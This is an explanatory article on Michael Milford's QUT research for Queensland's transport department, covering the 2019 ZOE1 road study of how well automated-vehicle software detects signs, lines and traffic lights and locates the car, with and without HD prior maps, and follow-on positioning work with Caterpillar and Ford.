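# Michael Milford's autonomous vehicle research and the Queensland road tests

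## Who ran the Queensland projects and what they wanted to know

Michael Milford is an Australian roboticist at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane who studies how machines work out where they are. In 2019 he led a team that manually drove a small electric car, with cameras and laser sensors on its roof, along about 1,200 km of road in south-east Queensland. The team wanted to know how many of the road signs, painted lines and traffic lights the software of an automated vehicle (one that does some or all of the driving itself) could recognise, and how precisely it could locate the car. The state's Department of Transport and Main Roads (TMR) commissioned the work because it manages the road network and had to decide whether the network needed changing.

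Milford came to road vehicles from research on how brains navigate and perceive. According to QUT, he models the neural mechanisms involved and uses them to build technology, for example for positioning vehicles at any hour and in any weather. Positioning, also called localisation in the research literature, means working out where the vehicle is. Milford specialises in visual place recognition, a form of positioning that matches the current camera image to stored images of known places. ATSE, the Australian academy of technology and engineering, elected him a fellow in 2022, and its profile *Professor Michael Milford* mentions collaborations with Ford and the machinery maker Caterpillar. He was deputy director of QUT's Centre for Robotics when the results of the road study came out. The Australian Shareholders' Association's *Queensland Investor Summit 2026* lists him as the centre's director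 and as the leader of a 2022–2027 research programme on a satellite-free alternative to GPS.

### What the software has to work out

Rakotonirainy, Glaser and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety (CHAD) Study*, split the driving task into three parts. An automated vehicle must understand its surroundings, both the road and the objects on it. It must predict what other road users will do in the next few moments and let them know what it is about to do. And it must react safely, which includes keeping its distance, obeying the road rules and avoiding harsh braking or swerving. Milford's road study dealt only with the first part, and only with things that don't move, the "static assets" of the Queensland Government's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Pilot*. It did not cover detecting pedestrians, cyclists or other cars.

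Even static features of the road are difficult for automated cars. QUT's *Queensland road trip set to test Artificial Intelligence on real Aussie roads* (2019), the university's announcement of the drives, listed four problems: lane markings, traffic lights, street signs and the vehicle's exact position. Milford said that on a country road with no centre line, a human driver imagines one, keeps to the left of it, and crosses it freely to get round an obstacle. This behaviour is very hard to reproduce in an automated car. In early tests, the software could mistake paint spilled from the back of a truck for a lane marking. GPS does not reliably give the vehicle's exact position, because it makes errors among tall buildings and reception is poor in tunnels.

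A camera needs decent light, but it records colour, lettering and painted shapes, which make up most of a sign, line or traffic light. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but it is better at capturing the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings than the wording on a sign. *Road Infrastructure Readiness Study* (2020), a flyer on the results from iMOVE, the Australian cooperative research centre that joins government, industry and universities on transport projects, describes how Milford's team used both sensors. The team used only cameras to find signs, lines and traffic lights, and thought that lidar would have improved only a fraction of the sign detections. For positioning, it tried each sensor separately. One program compared the camera image with a library of earlier images, and another did much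 the same with lidar data.

A prior map is a map made before the drive, which the car's software compares with its sensor data. A high-definition (HD) map is a prior map that records lanes, signs and lights to within centimetres. iMOVE's *HD mapping Australia's CAV future* describes using such a map to check the sensor data and to fill gaps when rain or an obstruction hides part of the scene. If the camera software reports a speed sign where the map has none, the mismatch suggests that the report may be wrong. If a truck hides a real sign, the software can still get the speed limit from the map.

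All of this depends on accurate positioning. Milford told QUT (2021) that a car that gets its location wrong will look up the wrong section of the HD map. The car could then apply the rules of one street while driving down another. The map also has to be current, and Milford warned that positioning systems would struggle with roadworks and other changes unless the car received updates about them.

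How much of this a vehicle needs depends on how much of the driving it does. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5, on a scale set by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. Cranenburgh's *Australian research is driving us closer to the cars of the future* (2021) gave Teslas as the example already on the road. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed to work in. A Level 5 vehicle has no such limits, and Amit Trivedi of TMR described it to Cranenburgh as a "couch on wheels". iMOVE's *HD maps for automated driving* states that prior maps are expected to be critical at Levels 4 and 5 and merely useful below that.

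### Why a road agency paid for the research

The project's practical purpose was to help local, state and federal transport agencies decide where to invest, according to iMOVE's project page, *How automated vehicles will interact with road infrastructure*. When QUT announced the drives, Mark Bailey, Queensland's transport minister at the time, also spoke of "our future infrastructure needs".

What road managers should invest in depends on which automated cars come into use. In early 2020, iMOVE reported that almost all the major manufacturers of automated vehicles were combining lidar with some form of HD map, and that one was using neither. If cars arrive with lidar and HD maps, a road manager may have to change very little at the roadside. It would supply information for the maps, such as the layout of intersections. It would also have to watch for road designs so repetitive that one place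 looks like the next, and for the removal of structures that cars use as landmarks. If cars arrive with neither lidar nor HD maps, the road manager would have more to do. It would need to provide consistent, unobstructed signs, better lighting, line markings within intersections, and clearer lines at roadworks.

Another option is to wait. iMOVE expected camera software to get better at night driving, and to the extent that it does, money spent on lighting signs for cameras is wasted. *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a parallel study for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, has a section titled "Better roads or smarter vehicles?"

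TMR already supplies the public and businesses with information about its roads, and it also needed to know what automated vehicles would require of that information. One question for a separate literature review was whether government in Australia might create the HD maps, curate them or just use them.

One reason for a state government to do this research, rather than leave it to carmakers, is that few major developers were working on Australia's open roads. Development is concentrated in the United States, Europe and China, as Rakotonirainy and colleagues note. Milford said in 2021 that European mapping products did not recognise distinctively Australian signs without customisation. Other Australian studies from 2019, by the toll-road company Transurban and by Austroads, had looked only at speed signs and lines on highways and motorways. Milford's study also covered ordinary urban and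 rural roads, more types of sign, traffic lights and positioning. It was the first in Australia to compare results with and without an annotated prior map, according to iMOVE's *Autonomous vehicles and Australian roads*.

### The four research questions

The final report set out to answer four questions, which in plainer words are these:

1. When computer vision and deep learning (software that learns from large numbers of examples) go back over a drive, how well do they account for what a competent human driver would have done about the signs and road markings? Where do they fail, and how?
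2. How do the existing roads, structures and signs affect a vehicle's ability to fix its position to within a few centimetres, the precision that automation calls for?
3. Which improvements to the infrastructure could make up for the shortcomings?
4. How do the other answers change with the technology on the car, from systems that mainly measure distance with lasers or radar to systems that rely mainly on cameras, such as those of the supplier Mobileye?

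The question about technology matters most to a road agency, because the worthwhile improvements differ so much between cars with lidar and HD maps and cars without them. The question about positioning sets a demanding standard, and the study's headline results for it are in metres rather than centimetres.

On the project page, Question 1 was originally about how existing signs and line markings would affect an automated vehicle's reliability and its main capabilities, including lane keeping. The final version is narrower and is about software that examines a drive afterwards. It suits the experiment better because a car driven by a person gives no direct evidence of how well a machine stays in its lane. The distance also shrank, from several thousand kilometres on the project page to the 1,200 that QUT was announcing by February 2019.

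### Two cars and two research teams

The road study was part of the Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving (CHAD) pilot. "Cooperative" means that the vehicles exchange messages with traffic lights and with each other. TMR led the pilot with QUT, iMOVE and the state's Motor Accident Insurance Commission, and Trivedi ran it for TMR. The reporter Brandon How put its cost at A$3.4 million in *First regional road test for Aussie autonomous vehicle*. The pilot was part of a wider state initiative on connected and automated vehicles, led by Miranda Blogg. She says in iMOVE's *Queensland's Cooperative & Automated Vehicle Initiative (CAVI)* that TMR first brought in iMOVE to get more from its investment and simplify the administration.

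The pilot had two cars, both electric Renault Zoes, and it is easy to confuse them.

The car in Milford's study, ZOE1, never drove itself, and the Queensland Government says it "is not automated". It carried three forward-facing cameras, a 360-degree camera, a roof lidar with 32 laser layers, satellite positioning equipment and two computers to log the data. A human drove it over three months, by day and night and in wet and dry weather, collecting about 20 terabytes of recordings. The software had no part in the driving, although QUT's publicity described the project as taking an artificial intelligence system on a road trip and Milford called the AI "our ultimate back-seat driver". When the software missed a give-way sign, it did so while processing a recording, so the error didn't affect how the car was driven. The team used open-source programs that it had trained or modified, not a carmaker's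 software. The study is therefore evidence of what a research group could get out of the sensor data in 2019, and only indirectly of how a commercial car would behave on the same roads.

Even a car that only recorded data involved an experienced engineering team, much back and forth with vendors, insurance, clearance for public roads and repeated debugging, according to Austroads' *How Automated Vehicles will Interact with Road Infrastructure*. Austroads lists QUT as the lead organisation and Milford as the contact, whereas iMOVE lists TMR as the project lead and QUT as the research organisation. Most likely, TMR was the client and Milford directed the science.

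ZOE2 was a separate Level 4 prototype from the French research institute VEDECOM. It could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in predefined areas, and outside them the driver had to take over. The Queensland Government's *Qld launches Oz's most advanced automated vehicle* (2019) gives its price as A$1.5 million and says the car would help the department prepare legislation, licensing and roads. QUT's road safety centre, under its director Andry Rakotonirainy, led the safety study that used it. iMOVE's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety Study* lists the study's four topics: how people take back control from the car, whether messages from roadside equipment make it safer, which hazards are peculiar to Australia, and what the public thinks. These questions are largely about people and traffic, while Milford's were about sensors and roads. QUT (2019) linked the two projects, describing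 ZOE1 as testing the road environment so that ZOE2 and later automated vehicles could operate safely. Cranenburgh calls Milford a member of the CHAD team, which is accurate for the pilot as a whole, but Milford did not lead the ZOE2 study and is not among the six people who wrote its 2023 report on Australian hazards.

Milford led the pilot's review of HD maps, a desk study of what governments and companies around the world were doing. The motoring club RACQ joined TMR, QUT and iMOVE for the review, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *High definition map collaboration essential to automated vehicle success* (2021).

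The main dates run as follows:

- August 2018: the road study begins, by Austroads' dating.
- 2019: ZOE1 covers its 1,200 km over three months. ZOE2 reaches Brisbane in June, and the minister launches it on 13 August.
- January 2020: TMR, QUT and iMOVE publish the road study's final report, which identifies prior maps as the biggest single aid to performance.
- July to December 2020: Milford's team carries out the map review, between dates that QUT gives as 13 July and 14 December.
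- January 2021: the partners release the map review.
- 2023: funding for the ZOE2 safety study, which began in 2018, comes to an end.

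## What the 2019 road study found about signs, lines and traffic lights

Without a prior map, the software in Milford's study correctly recognised about 40% of road signs by day and 20% at night. It also made more false detections than there were signs, either reporting signs that weren't there or putting real ones in the wrong category. It did better with painted lines, at about 75% correct by day and 85% at night, and it found about two-thirds of the traffic lights on arterial roads. When the team added a map that already recorded the signs and lights, the scores for both rose to 95–98%.

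### How the team tested the software

TMR wanted to test the kind of software that driverless cars might eventually use, but it could not get a carmaker's. The Queensland Government's *Queensland gets ready for automated vehicles* says manufacturers control their technology so tightly that road agencies are "left guessing". It also argues that the driver-assistance features in cars already on sale, which other Australian studies were examining, were unlikely to carry over to driverless ones. QUT's researchers therefore adapted open-source programs instead.

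The programs used only the cameras for these three tasks. Three of the cameras faced forwards, one with a 70° field of view and two with 39°. iMOVE's *Like to carry out some CAV research but need a car* describes the narrower two as a stereo pair. A narrower view puts more pixels on a distant sign but takes in less of the roadside. A satellite receiver with real-time kinematic correction, which cuts GPS errors to centimetres in good conditions, recorded the car's position.

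The routes were in and around Brisbane and covered six types of road in Austroads' classification, from urban motorways to quiet sealed country roads. Before the drives, QUT (2019) said the team would check the data each day to see how the software had responded. The drives included wet roads, but iMOVE's flyer gives no separate score for rain because it breaks the results down only by type of road and by day and night. After the drives, iMOVE suggested tropical thunderstorms as a subject for further research with the car, so the 2019 recordings probably contain little of Queensland's worst weather.

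The study used a human driver as the standard of comparison, according to the Queensland Government. This is reasonable for signs, since a competent driver can be expected to see a give-way sign and know what it means.

The transport minister, Mark Bailey, said the team used the 20 terabytes of recordings to train and refine the algorithms. Software does better on images that resemble its training examples, so the scores would be somewhat inflated if the team tested the software on stretches of road it had also used for training. The flyer doesn't explain how the team separated the training and test recordings.

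### Signs

The team looked at speed, give-way, no-right-turn, pedestrian-crossing and speed-hump signs. The first three columns of figures below come from iMOVE's flyer. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of the software's reports that were right. Arterial roads are a city's main through-roads, and collector roads link them to local streets.

| Road or time | Signs assessed | Correct | False detections | Share of reports that were right |
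| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 4,648 | 20% | 165% | 11% |
| Rural | 3,878 | 35% | 175% | 17% |
| Arterial | 13,960 | 45% | 120% | 27% |
| Collector | 15,766 | 40% | 120% | 25% |
| All roads, day | 29,940 | 40% | 120% | 25% |
| All roads, night | 9,074 | 20% | 180% | 10% |

The false detections can exceed 100% because the flyer expresses them as a percentage of the real signs, and a program can mistake any number of other things for signs. If ZOE1 passes 100 signs by day, the software reports 40 of them correctly and makes 120 false reports, so one report in four is right. At night, it reports 20 out of 100 correctly and makes 180 false reports, so one in ten is right.

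This arithmetic assumes that both figures are percentages of the number of real signs. iMOVE's description of the 120% as "more than the total number of signs" supports that reading.

Some of the false reports were real signs that the software put in the wrong category, for instance by reading a 60 sign as an 80, but this can't explain all of them. In the daytime example, the software got 40 signs right, which left only 60 that it could have misread. If each sign produced at most one report, at least 60 of the 120 false reports did not come from real signs. The flyer's legend has a label for such cases, in which the software took other road assets for signs.

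A car that misses a give-way sign may fail to give way, while one that detects a lower speed limit sign that isn't there may slow down for no reason. Engineers can usually reduce one type of error, while increasing the other, by changing how confident the software must be before it reports a sign. A stricter setting would have reduced the false detections (120%), but probably also the correct ones (40%).

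Motorways had the lowest score, which is surprising because they are otherwise simple. QUT also reported that accuracy was lower on motorways and rural roads than the overall figure of 40%. Electronic speed signs may be part of the reason. The other two 2019 studies that iMOVE summarises, by Transurban and Austroads, both found that cameras read these signs badly, and Austroads blamed low refresh rates. An electronic sign flickers too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can capture it when it is partly dark.

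Darkness, or something that came with it, made the software perform worse. The choice of roads after dark can't explain the whole fall in the night-time score. Even if ZOE1 had driven past all the motorway and rural signs at night and none by day, the mix of roads alone would have lowered the score only to about 28%, and the actual score was 20%.

It is less clear what the study counted as a sign. Its total of 39,014 is about 33 for every kilometre ZOE1 drove. When the University of Adelaide's Centre for Automotive Safety Research surveyed roads in the Australian Capital Territory with a commercial camera system, it detected 1,963 speed limit signs in 1,349 km, or about 1.5 per kilometre. ZOE1's team included more types of sign and many city streets, but a twentyfold difference suggests that it counted the same sign more than once when it appeared in several images or on several trips.

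If so, the 40% may understate how well the software would work in a moving car, which would capture several images of each sign as it approached. If the software had an independent 40% chance of finding the sign in each image, it would find it at least once in five images 92% of the time. The chances aren't independent, since a branch that hides a sign in one image usually hides it in the next. Still, software that combined successive images would probably find more than 40% of the signs, and it could also discard some of the false detections that appeared in only one image.

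iMOVE's flyer illustrates several causes of failure: the orientation of the sign, the lighting, water on the camera, objects in the way and signs out of context. The last of these would presumably include a speed sign that a driver can see from the main road but that applies to a side street. Reading such a sign correctly is only half the task, because the software also has to work out whether it applies to the car.

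### Painted lines

The software did best with lines on motorways and other highways, where it had so much trouble with signs. It was correct about 85% of the time on highways and 70% on arterial and other roads. These scores cover only straight stretches and bends of up to 30°, which made up 95% of the 1,200 km. The remaining 5% would include most turns at intersections, which require some of the hardest steering.

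Intersections were the software's main weakness. It could fill in a short gap or a poorly defined stretch of a line, but it had difficulty continuing a line across an intersection, where the lane markings often stop on one side and resume on the other. Stop lines and pedestrian crossings also caused problems, because they too are painted stripes and lie close to the lane markings.

Most of the other problems came from the state of the road surface. Ghost lines are traces of old markings that still show after a road crew has removed or covered them, and they can look like current markings to a camera. At roadworks, crews often mark temporary lanes with "stick and stomp", small plastic markers glued to the road, which form a much fainter line than paint. Cracks in the road can also look like lines, and water can hide the lane markings.

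Detecting lines was the only task the cameras did better at night, with 85% correct compared with 75% by day. iMOVE doesn't explain why, but headlights on reflective paint probably help, and there are fewer shadows. The Austroads study of highway markings listed variable lighting and shadows from trees and roadside furniture among the things that made lines harder to detect. Because the cameras did worse on signs at night but better on lines, it would be wrong to say that cameras in this study generally failed in the dark.

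The line scores are also less informative than the sign scores because the flyer doesn't include how often the software reported a line where there was none. QUT's early tests had already produced one such case, with the spilled paint. A system that scored 75% would be fairly usable if it reported few false lines, but not if it reported many.

### Traffic lights

On arterial roads the software found about 68% of the traffic lights and had a false detection rate of 85%. If that rate is a percentage of the real lights, as assumed for signs, 100 real lights would produce 153 detections, of which 68, or 44%, would be correct. The software did better by day than at night.

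In some of the false detections, the software mistook railway signals beside the road or light displays at service stations for traffic lights. Drops of water on the lens caused others. A human driver rules out a service station's lights without thinking, because they are in the wrong place and nothing about the road suggests an intersection, but software that looks mainly for a pattern of bright coloured lights has much less information to use.

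The team did not try to recognise whether a light was red, yellow or green, so the 68% score covers only finding the light. To decide whether to stop, a car would also have to read the colour and, at a large intersection, identify which signal applies to its lane.

### What the prior map added

With an annotated map, the software was right about 98% of the time for traffic lights and between 95% and 97% of the time for signs. The sources differ slightly on the figures for signs. iMOVE's flyer gives "around 95%" in the text and 96% in its chart, while iMOVE's article on the final report gives 97% and QUT's release gives "more than 97 per cent". The chart also gives the score without a map as 45% instead of 40%, for the same 29,940 daytime signs.

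The flyer describes the map as a way to "compare and verify" what the cameras detect. The system can accept a detected sign that also appears on the map and discard one that doesn't.

Checking detections against the map can remove false ones, but it can't add signs the camera missed. If the camera finds 40 signs in 100, even a perfect check leaves only those 40. To reach 95, the system may have accepted the map's entry when the camera detected nothing, or used the entry to decide where to look, so that a faint or half-hidden shape was enough to count. Alternatively, the team may have tried the map on easier signs. The flyer doesn't specify which happened.

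An annotated map already contains the answers to the test. Someone has recorded a give-way sign at a particular corner, and the test checks whether the system can report that sign there. Given a perfect map and an exact position, a car could score 100% with its cameras switched off. The high scores are therefore good evidence that looking up a sign works when the map is right, but much weaker evidence that the map improved detection by the cameras. A run with the map alone would have shown how much the cameras contributed, but the flyer doesn't report one.

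The with-map result for signs also rests on a small sample of 255 cases, compared with 29,940 without a map. If the 255 were independent and chosen at random, the true score would lie between about 93% and 98%, still far above 40%. But if they were repeated sightings, they may come from a short stretch of road. At ZOE1's average of 33 sightings per kilometre, 255 would amount to about 8 km of driving, which is unlikely to include all the kinds of road and lighting in the full dataset.

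The test is least informative about outdated maps. When a road crew puts up a temporary 40 sign, a system that relies on the map will discard the camera's correct reading. In Transurban's trial of commercial cars on the region's motorways, the digital maps were sometimes incorrect. Milford therefore warned that cars would need updates about changes such as temporary signs. A harder test would use a map made some months before the drive and score the changed signs separately.

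A map can record where a traffic light stands, which helps with the railway signals and service stations, but it can't show what colour the light is at a given moment. The car still has to get the colour from a camera or from a radio message sent by the intersection, which ZOE2 had the equipment to receive.

iMOVE concludes that prior mapping improved performance significantly on everything the team assessed, including lines. Its flyer gives before-and-after figures for signs and traffic lights but none for lines, so that part of the conclusion is hard to check.

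### How far the results apply to commercial cars

The 133-page final report, *How Automated Vehicles Will Interact with Road Infrastructure Now and in the Future*, found that training the software on Australian examples improved it, but only to a level "insufficient for safe autonomous operation". The researchers attributed most of the failures to their own approach, above all to "the relatively small amount of training and development of the algorithms". They also had no techniques for handling the highly varied lane markings at intersections.

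This caveat affects the study's main purpose as well as its scores, because TMR wanted to know what was wrong with the roads. If the software missed a sign because it had been trained on too few examples of it, cutting back a branch wouldn't have helped. Some failures clearly involved the road, such as those with hidden signs or ghost lines, but the percentages don't separate these from training failures.

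Companies that sell driving software have far more data to train on. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a private dataset owned by the chipmaker Qualcomm. It covers many countries, is substantially larger than the usual academic collections and includes labels for objects up to 200 metres away. Public Australian data is still scarce by comparison. In *SydneyScapes*, Lyu, Berrio and colleagues (2025) argued that developers need locally labelled images, and released 756 of them from Sydney and nearby cities.

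The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of what a commercial system would have managed, even in 2019. In the Austroads study of that year, a product from the supplier Mobileye found 99% of the speed signs that human surveyors found. Commercial systems have improved since then, though they still make mistakes. The University of Queensland (2026) recorded more than 500 safety-critical events in over 100 days with a Tesla on the state's roads, but described the technology as far more capable than many people realise.

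The kinds of failure probably carry over to other systems better than the percentages do. A wet lens or a truck in front of a sign can obstruct any camera's view, and any software that looks for lines will encounter intersections that have none. More training should help a great deal with unfamiliar signs and railway signals, but much less with a sign the camera can't see. Running a newer program on the same recordings could show how much of the 2019 result was due to the software. iMOVE originally planned to release the dataset to other researchers, partly so that they could repeat or extend the evaluation.

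## Experiments on positioning and the review of HD maps

Milford's team also used ZOE1's recordings to test how well software could locate the car. With camera images, the software was within 10 m of the true position about 95% of the time by day, but only 55% at night. With lidar, it was within 1 m about 70–80% of the time, both by day and at night. A car that drives itself on an HD map needs far more precision than either method achieved. Milford's group worked on similar positioning problems with Caterpillar and Ford, and in 2020 it reviewed how governments and companies make and maintain HD maps.

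### How the software located ZOE1

The camera method was visual place recognition, in which software compares the car's current camera image with images stored from an earlier drive. Each stored image is labelled with the position where it was taken, and the software reports the position of the best match as the car's. Programs of this kind usually use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes the scene, then compare the lists, because a shadow or a change of weather would spoil a pixel-by-pixel match.

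*Visual place recognition* (Lowry, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2016), a survey that Milford co-wrote, describes two of the main difficulties. A place can look very different from one visit to the next, and different places can look almost identical (perceptual aliasing). Solving one tends to worsen the other. Software tolerant enough to match a street at night to a midday image is also more likely to accept an image of the wrong street.

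The lidar method was similar, according to iMOVE's flyer. The software compared a laser scan, a three-dimensional cloud of points, with stored scans. This takes a lot of computing, so the team processed only one scan a second. A car at 60 km/h travels about 17 m in that time, and a production vehicle would need new positions more often.

The flyer lists two totals for daytime frames (5,378 and 3,988) and two for night frames (14,858 and 3,224). The smaller total in each pair is probably for lidar, which was limited to one frame a second. If so, the lidar results come from about two hours of driving, out of three months of recordings. Lidar scored 80% in one lighting condition and 72% in the other. The flyer describes lidar as unaffected by darkness, which is fair given that the camera's score fell by 40 percentage points.

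### How the errors compare with a traffic lane

The standard urban lane in Australia is 3.5 m wide, according to iMOVE's *Safely deploying automated vehicles on Australian roads*. A small car about 1.7 m wide has roughly 0.9 m to spare on each side in the middle of the lane. If it steered by a position 1 m off to the side, its wheels would cross the line. The lidar error exceeded 1 m in 20–28% of scans. The 10 m error tolerance for the camera is nearly three lane widths.

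The flyer doesn't separate error along the road from error across it, but some of the error was probably along the road. When a car repeats a route that is already in the library, the software can easily match an image from slightly further along the same road and so misjudge the car's position. This does little harm on an open stretch, but it matters more near a stop line, where a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds.

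The study's research question was about "a few centimetres precision", according to Austroads' *Future Vehicles Trials*. In *Improving Worst Case Visual Localization Coverage*, Hausler, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite a more exact requirement from earlier research. From Level 3, at which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request, the sideways error on US freeways should be no more than 20 cm at least 95% of the time. On urban streets the limit is 10 cm, both sideways and lengthways. ZOE1's camera software also reached 95% by day, but with a tolerance of 10 m, a hundred times the urban limit.

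A position accurate to within 10 m is enough to pick out the relevant part of a map, and a finer method can then work out the exact position. Most precise camera systems work in these two stages.

The scores don't show how large the other errors were. A match to a lookalike place could put the car in another suburb, and that would count the same as an error of 11 m.

### Why the position was sometimes wrong

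The camera software did worst at night and on rural roads, where the scenery is more repetitive and distinctive landmarks are rarer. Repetitive scenery caused trouble elsewhere too, and iMOVE also listed uneven lighting and motion blur as problems. Blur may account for part of the drop in performance at night, because the camera needs longer exposures in the dark and the car moves further during each one.

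Lidar had a different weakness, because it records temporary objects along with permanent ones. A passing truck adds a large flat surface that the stored scan doesn't have, and it hides the buildings behind it. Scaffolding is harder to deal with because it may stand for months. If it was up when the team made the map, the map includes it as part of the street, and the match gets worse when builders take it down.

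iMOVE thought that software combining camera and lidar data, with a prior map, would probably locate a car adequately in most conditions. This was an expectation, and the flyer gives no score for the combination. It would help where the two sensors fail for different reasons, as they do at night. It would help less in the places that Milford named in 2021 as not yet reliable enough, heavy rain and tunnels, because both sensors can have difficulty there.

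### Underground positioning with Caterpillar

Milford's group was already working on tunnels and repetitive scenery in mines. *LookUP* (Zeng, Jacobson and colleagues, 2019), a project with Caterpillar, explains why lidar cannot reliably locate a vehicle in a long, uniform tunnel. Lidar measures the distance to the walls accurately, but the readings are much the same throughout the tunnel, so they give almost no information about how far along it the vehicle is. There is no GPS underground to correct the position.

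Their system used two cameras. It matched images from the forward-facing camera to a stored library, as ZOE1's camera software did. This gave a first estimate of position, which could be no more precise than the spacing of the stored images. The second camera pointed at the ceiling, where dust and the lights of other vehicles affected it less. A mine ceiling is nearly flat, and in theory four matching points on a flat surface are enough to calculate how a camera has moved between two images of it. The software therefore took the stored ceiling image closest to the first estimate, matched points between it and the current ceiling image, and corrected the estimate.

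Pipes, wires and rough rock gave misleading matches, so a neural network chose which points to match. A program labelled the network's training examples automatically, marking each point as good or bad according to whether its match agreed with the others. If fewer than 60% of the matches agreed, or the correction was more than 2 m, the system kept its first estimate.

The team tested LookUP on about 50 km of recordings from two mines. The average error was about 1.2 m, compared with about 9.4 m for the group's earlier system. The ceiling camera accounted for less than half of that improvement. Zeng and colleagues also left out every image for which the first stage was wrong by more than 10 m, and measured the errors against a more accurate reference than before. Under the same test conditions, the ceiling camera reduced the average error by up to 27% on a single drive.

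LookUP processed about five images a second on a desktop computer, which the team considered fast enough for a mining vehicle. This rate excluded the first stage, which the team had computed in advance. The system did not steer a vehicle.

### The research with Ford

The Ford project began in January 2022 and ran for two years. QUT says the project won a research award from Intelligent Transport Systems Australia. Milford summarised the results as positioning methods that use surrounding vehicles to avoid getting lost, adapt to different places, and allow for changes in the environment. The first of these would use surrounding traffic as a source of information, whereas traffic in the way was a problem for ZOE1.

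In their work on adapting to places, Hausler, Xu and colleagues argued that a good average score is of limited use to an automated vehicle if positioning keeps failing on some stretches of road. A car with several cameras may be able to avoid these failures, since a side camera may have a clear view of buildings where the front camera captures only traffic and open sky.

Their method needs two drives before the car goes into service. The first builds a three-dimensional map from the images. On the second, a more accurate system records the true position, and the software calculates how far off each of four cameras would have been. It then picks the best camera for each 40 m of road. The choice depends on the square of the error, so a camera that is occasionally wrong by a metre scores worse than one that is often wrong by a few centimetres. The penalty stops growing beyond 2 m because the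 researchers regarded any larger error as catastrophic.

They tested the method on recordings that Ford had made in Michigan, divided into 53 stretches of about 1 km. A stretch failed if the software located fewer than 30% of the images to within 25 cm. With the best single camera for each stretch, 8 of the 53 failed. When the software could switch cameras every 40 m, only one failed. The average share of images located to within 25 cm, shown in the table, changed much less. The map dates from August 2017, and all the test drives except the last took place that October.

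| Type of road | Best single camera | Camera chosen for each place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 52.6% | 58.7% |
| Airport | 55.4% | 58.7% |
| Urban | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| University | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| Suburban | 72.1% | 75.1% |
| 1 km of highway, May 2022 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The last row shows results for images taken in rain, nearly five years after the mapping drive. The software located almost none of them to within 25 cm, however it chose the camera, but it placed about 95% within 5 m. One kilometre of highway isn't much evidence, and the test can't separate the effect of the rain from that of the map's age. But it suggests that a map can still identify the place long after it is no longer accurate enough to keep a car in its lane.

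Even the best results fall short of the requirement the paper cites. A stretch of road passed with 30% of its images positioned to within 25 cm, but the requirement is 95% within 10 or 20 cm.

In *DisPlacing Objects*, Hausler, Garg and colleagues (2023) asked whether knowing its position helps a car to detect objects. Their software finds a stored image of the current place and compares it with the current camera image. If the detector reports a vehicle where the scene looks the same as it did on the mapping drive, the report is probably false, but if that part of the scene has changed, the vehicle may be real. Unlike ZOE1's annotated map, which helped only with signs and lights that someone had already recorded, this method needs only an ordinary image of the place and works on objects that aren't on any map.

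The researchers tested the software on public recordings from Oxford and Zurich. They set the detector to find 95% of the vehicles and measured what share of its detections were correct. In Oxford, the average share rose from 73.3% to 81.1%. In Zurich, where the software had no local training, it rose from 70.8% to 74.5%.

Much of the Oxford gain may not have come from the map. The same kind of network reached 80.9% when the team trained it without the stored images. One drive, filmed at dusk by a side camera, accounts for some of this. Excluding that drive, the network scored about 82.2% with the map and 80.9% without it. The map made more difference on another measure, which balances missed vehicles against false reports at the software's normal setting. On that measure, the original detector scored 83.2, the network without a map 84.6 and the network with one 87.0.

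The method also depends on finding the right stored image. In one example the software retrieved an image of the wrong place and detected vehicles poorly as a result. Such mistakes had little effect on the overall scores, but the team had made them less likely by dividing Oxford into 49 areas and searching only the correct one.

### Positioning research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on the failures that ZOE1 ran into. *Ensemble-Based Event Camera Place Recognition Under Varying Illumination* (2025) deals with darkness. An event camera registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures at intervals, so it produces less blur and works better in poor light. The paper uses recordings of six drives along an 8 km route in Brisbane. The software uses one sunset drive as the reference and tries to match the others, including one at night, to it.

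Two 2026 papers address decisions that any place recognition system requires. *Automatic Map Density Selection for Locally-Performant Visual Place Recognition* covers how densely to store images. Storing more images gives a more precise position but takes more memory and search time, and a rural road may need a different spacing from a city street. *Quantile Transfer for Reliable Operating Point Selection in Visual Place Recognition* deals with how good a match must be before the software accepts it. If the threshold is too low, the car accepts lookalike places, and if it is too high, the car often has no position.

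Milford is also leading a project on the Local Positioning System, a map-based alternative to GPS for tunnels, city centres and other places where satellite signals are weak. According to QUT (2025), the project has a budget of A$224,000, and its industry partners are TMR, RACQ and Toyota. Information Age's *Toyota and Australian scientists test GPS alternative* reported that field tests on cars and e-scooters had begun, after more than two years of earlier trials with partners including Ford.

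This system has a different purpose from ZOE1's positioning software. Milford told Information Age that many customers don't need to track an object continuously and only want to know where it last moved or stopped. That is useful for finding a scooter, but a car needs a new position many times a second to stay in its lane. iMOVE's *The Trusted Transport Positioning System* mentions automated vehicles among the intended uses, and its objectives include a detailed evaluation in tunnels and inner cities, but it gives no accuracy figures so far.

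### The 2021 review of HD maps

The map review followed from the road study's suggestion that road managers might help build and maintain prior maps. It addressed what the maps should contain, how much of the network they should cover, which file formats to use, how to collect the data and keep it current, and who would pay.

An HD map is more detailed and more accurate than the map in a navigation app. It must show a stop line, for example, at its true position on the earth and at the correct distance from the kerb. Milford told QUT (2021) that the maps then available lacked some of the necessary information, as well as links to information about road changes.

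Carmakers and map companies do most of the mapping. According to iMOVE, they were looking into using the sensors on ordinary production cars to create and maintain the maps. Customers' cars pass a given corner every day and could report that a sign has gone, whereas a survey vehicle might pass only once a year. Cars can report a change only after it has happened, but a road agency knows about roadworks in advance, so Milford thought government notifications could be very important. He also wanted governments to have some oversight because the maps raise serious privacy questions.

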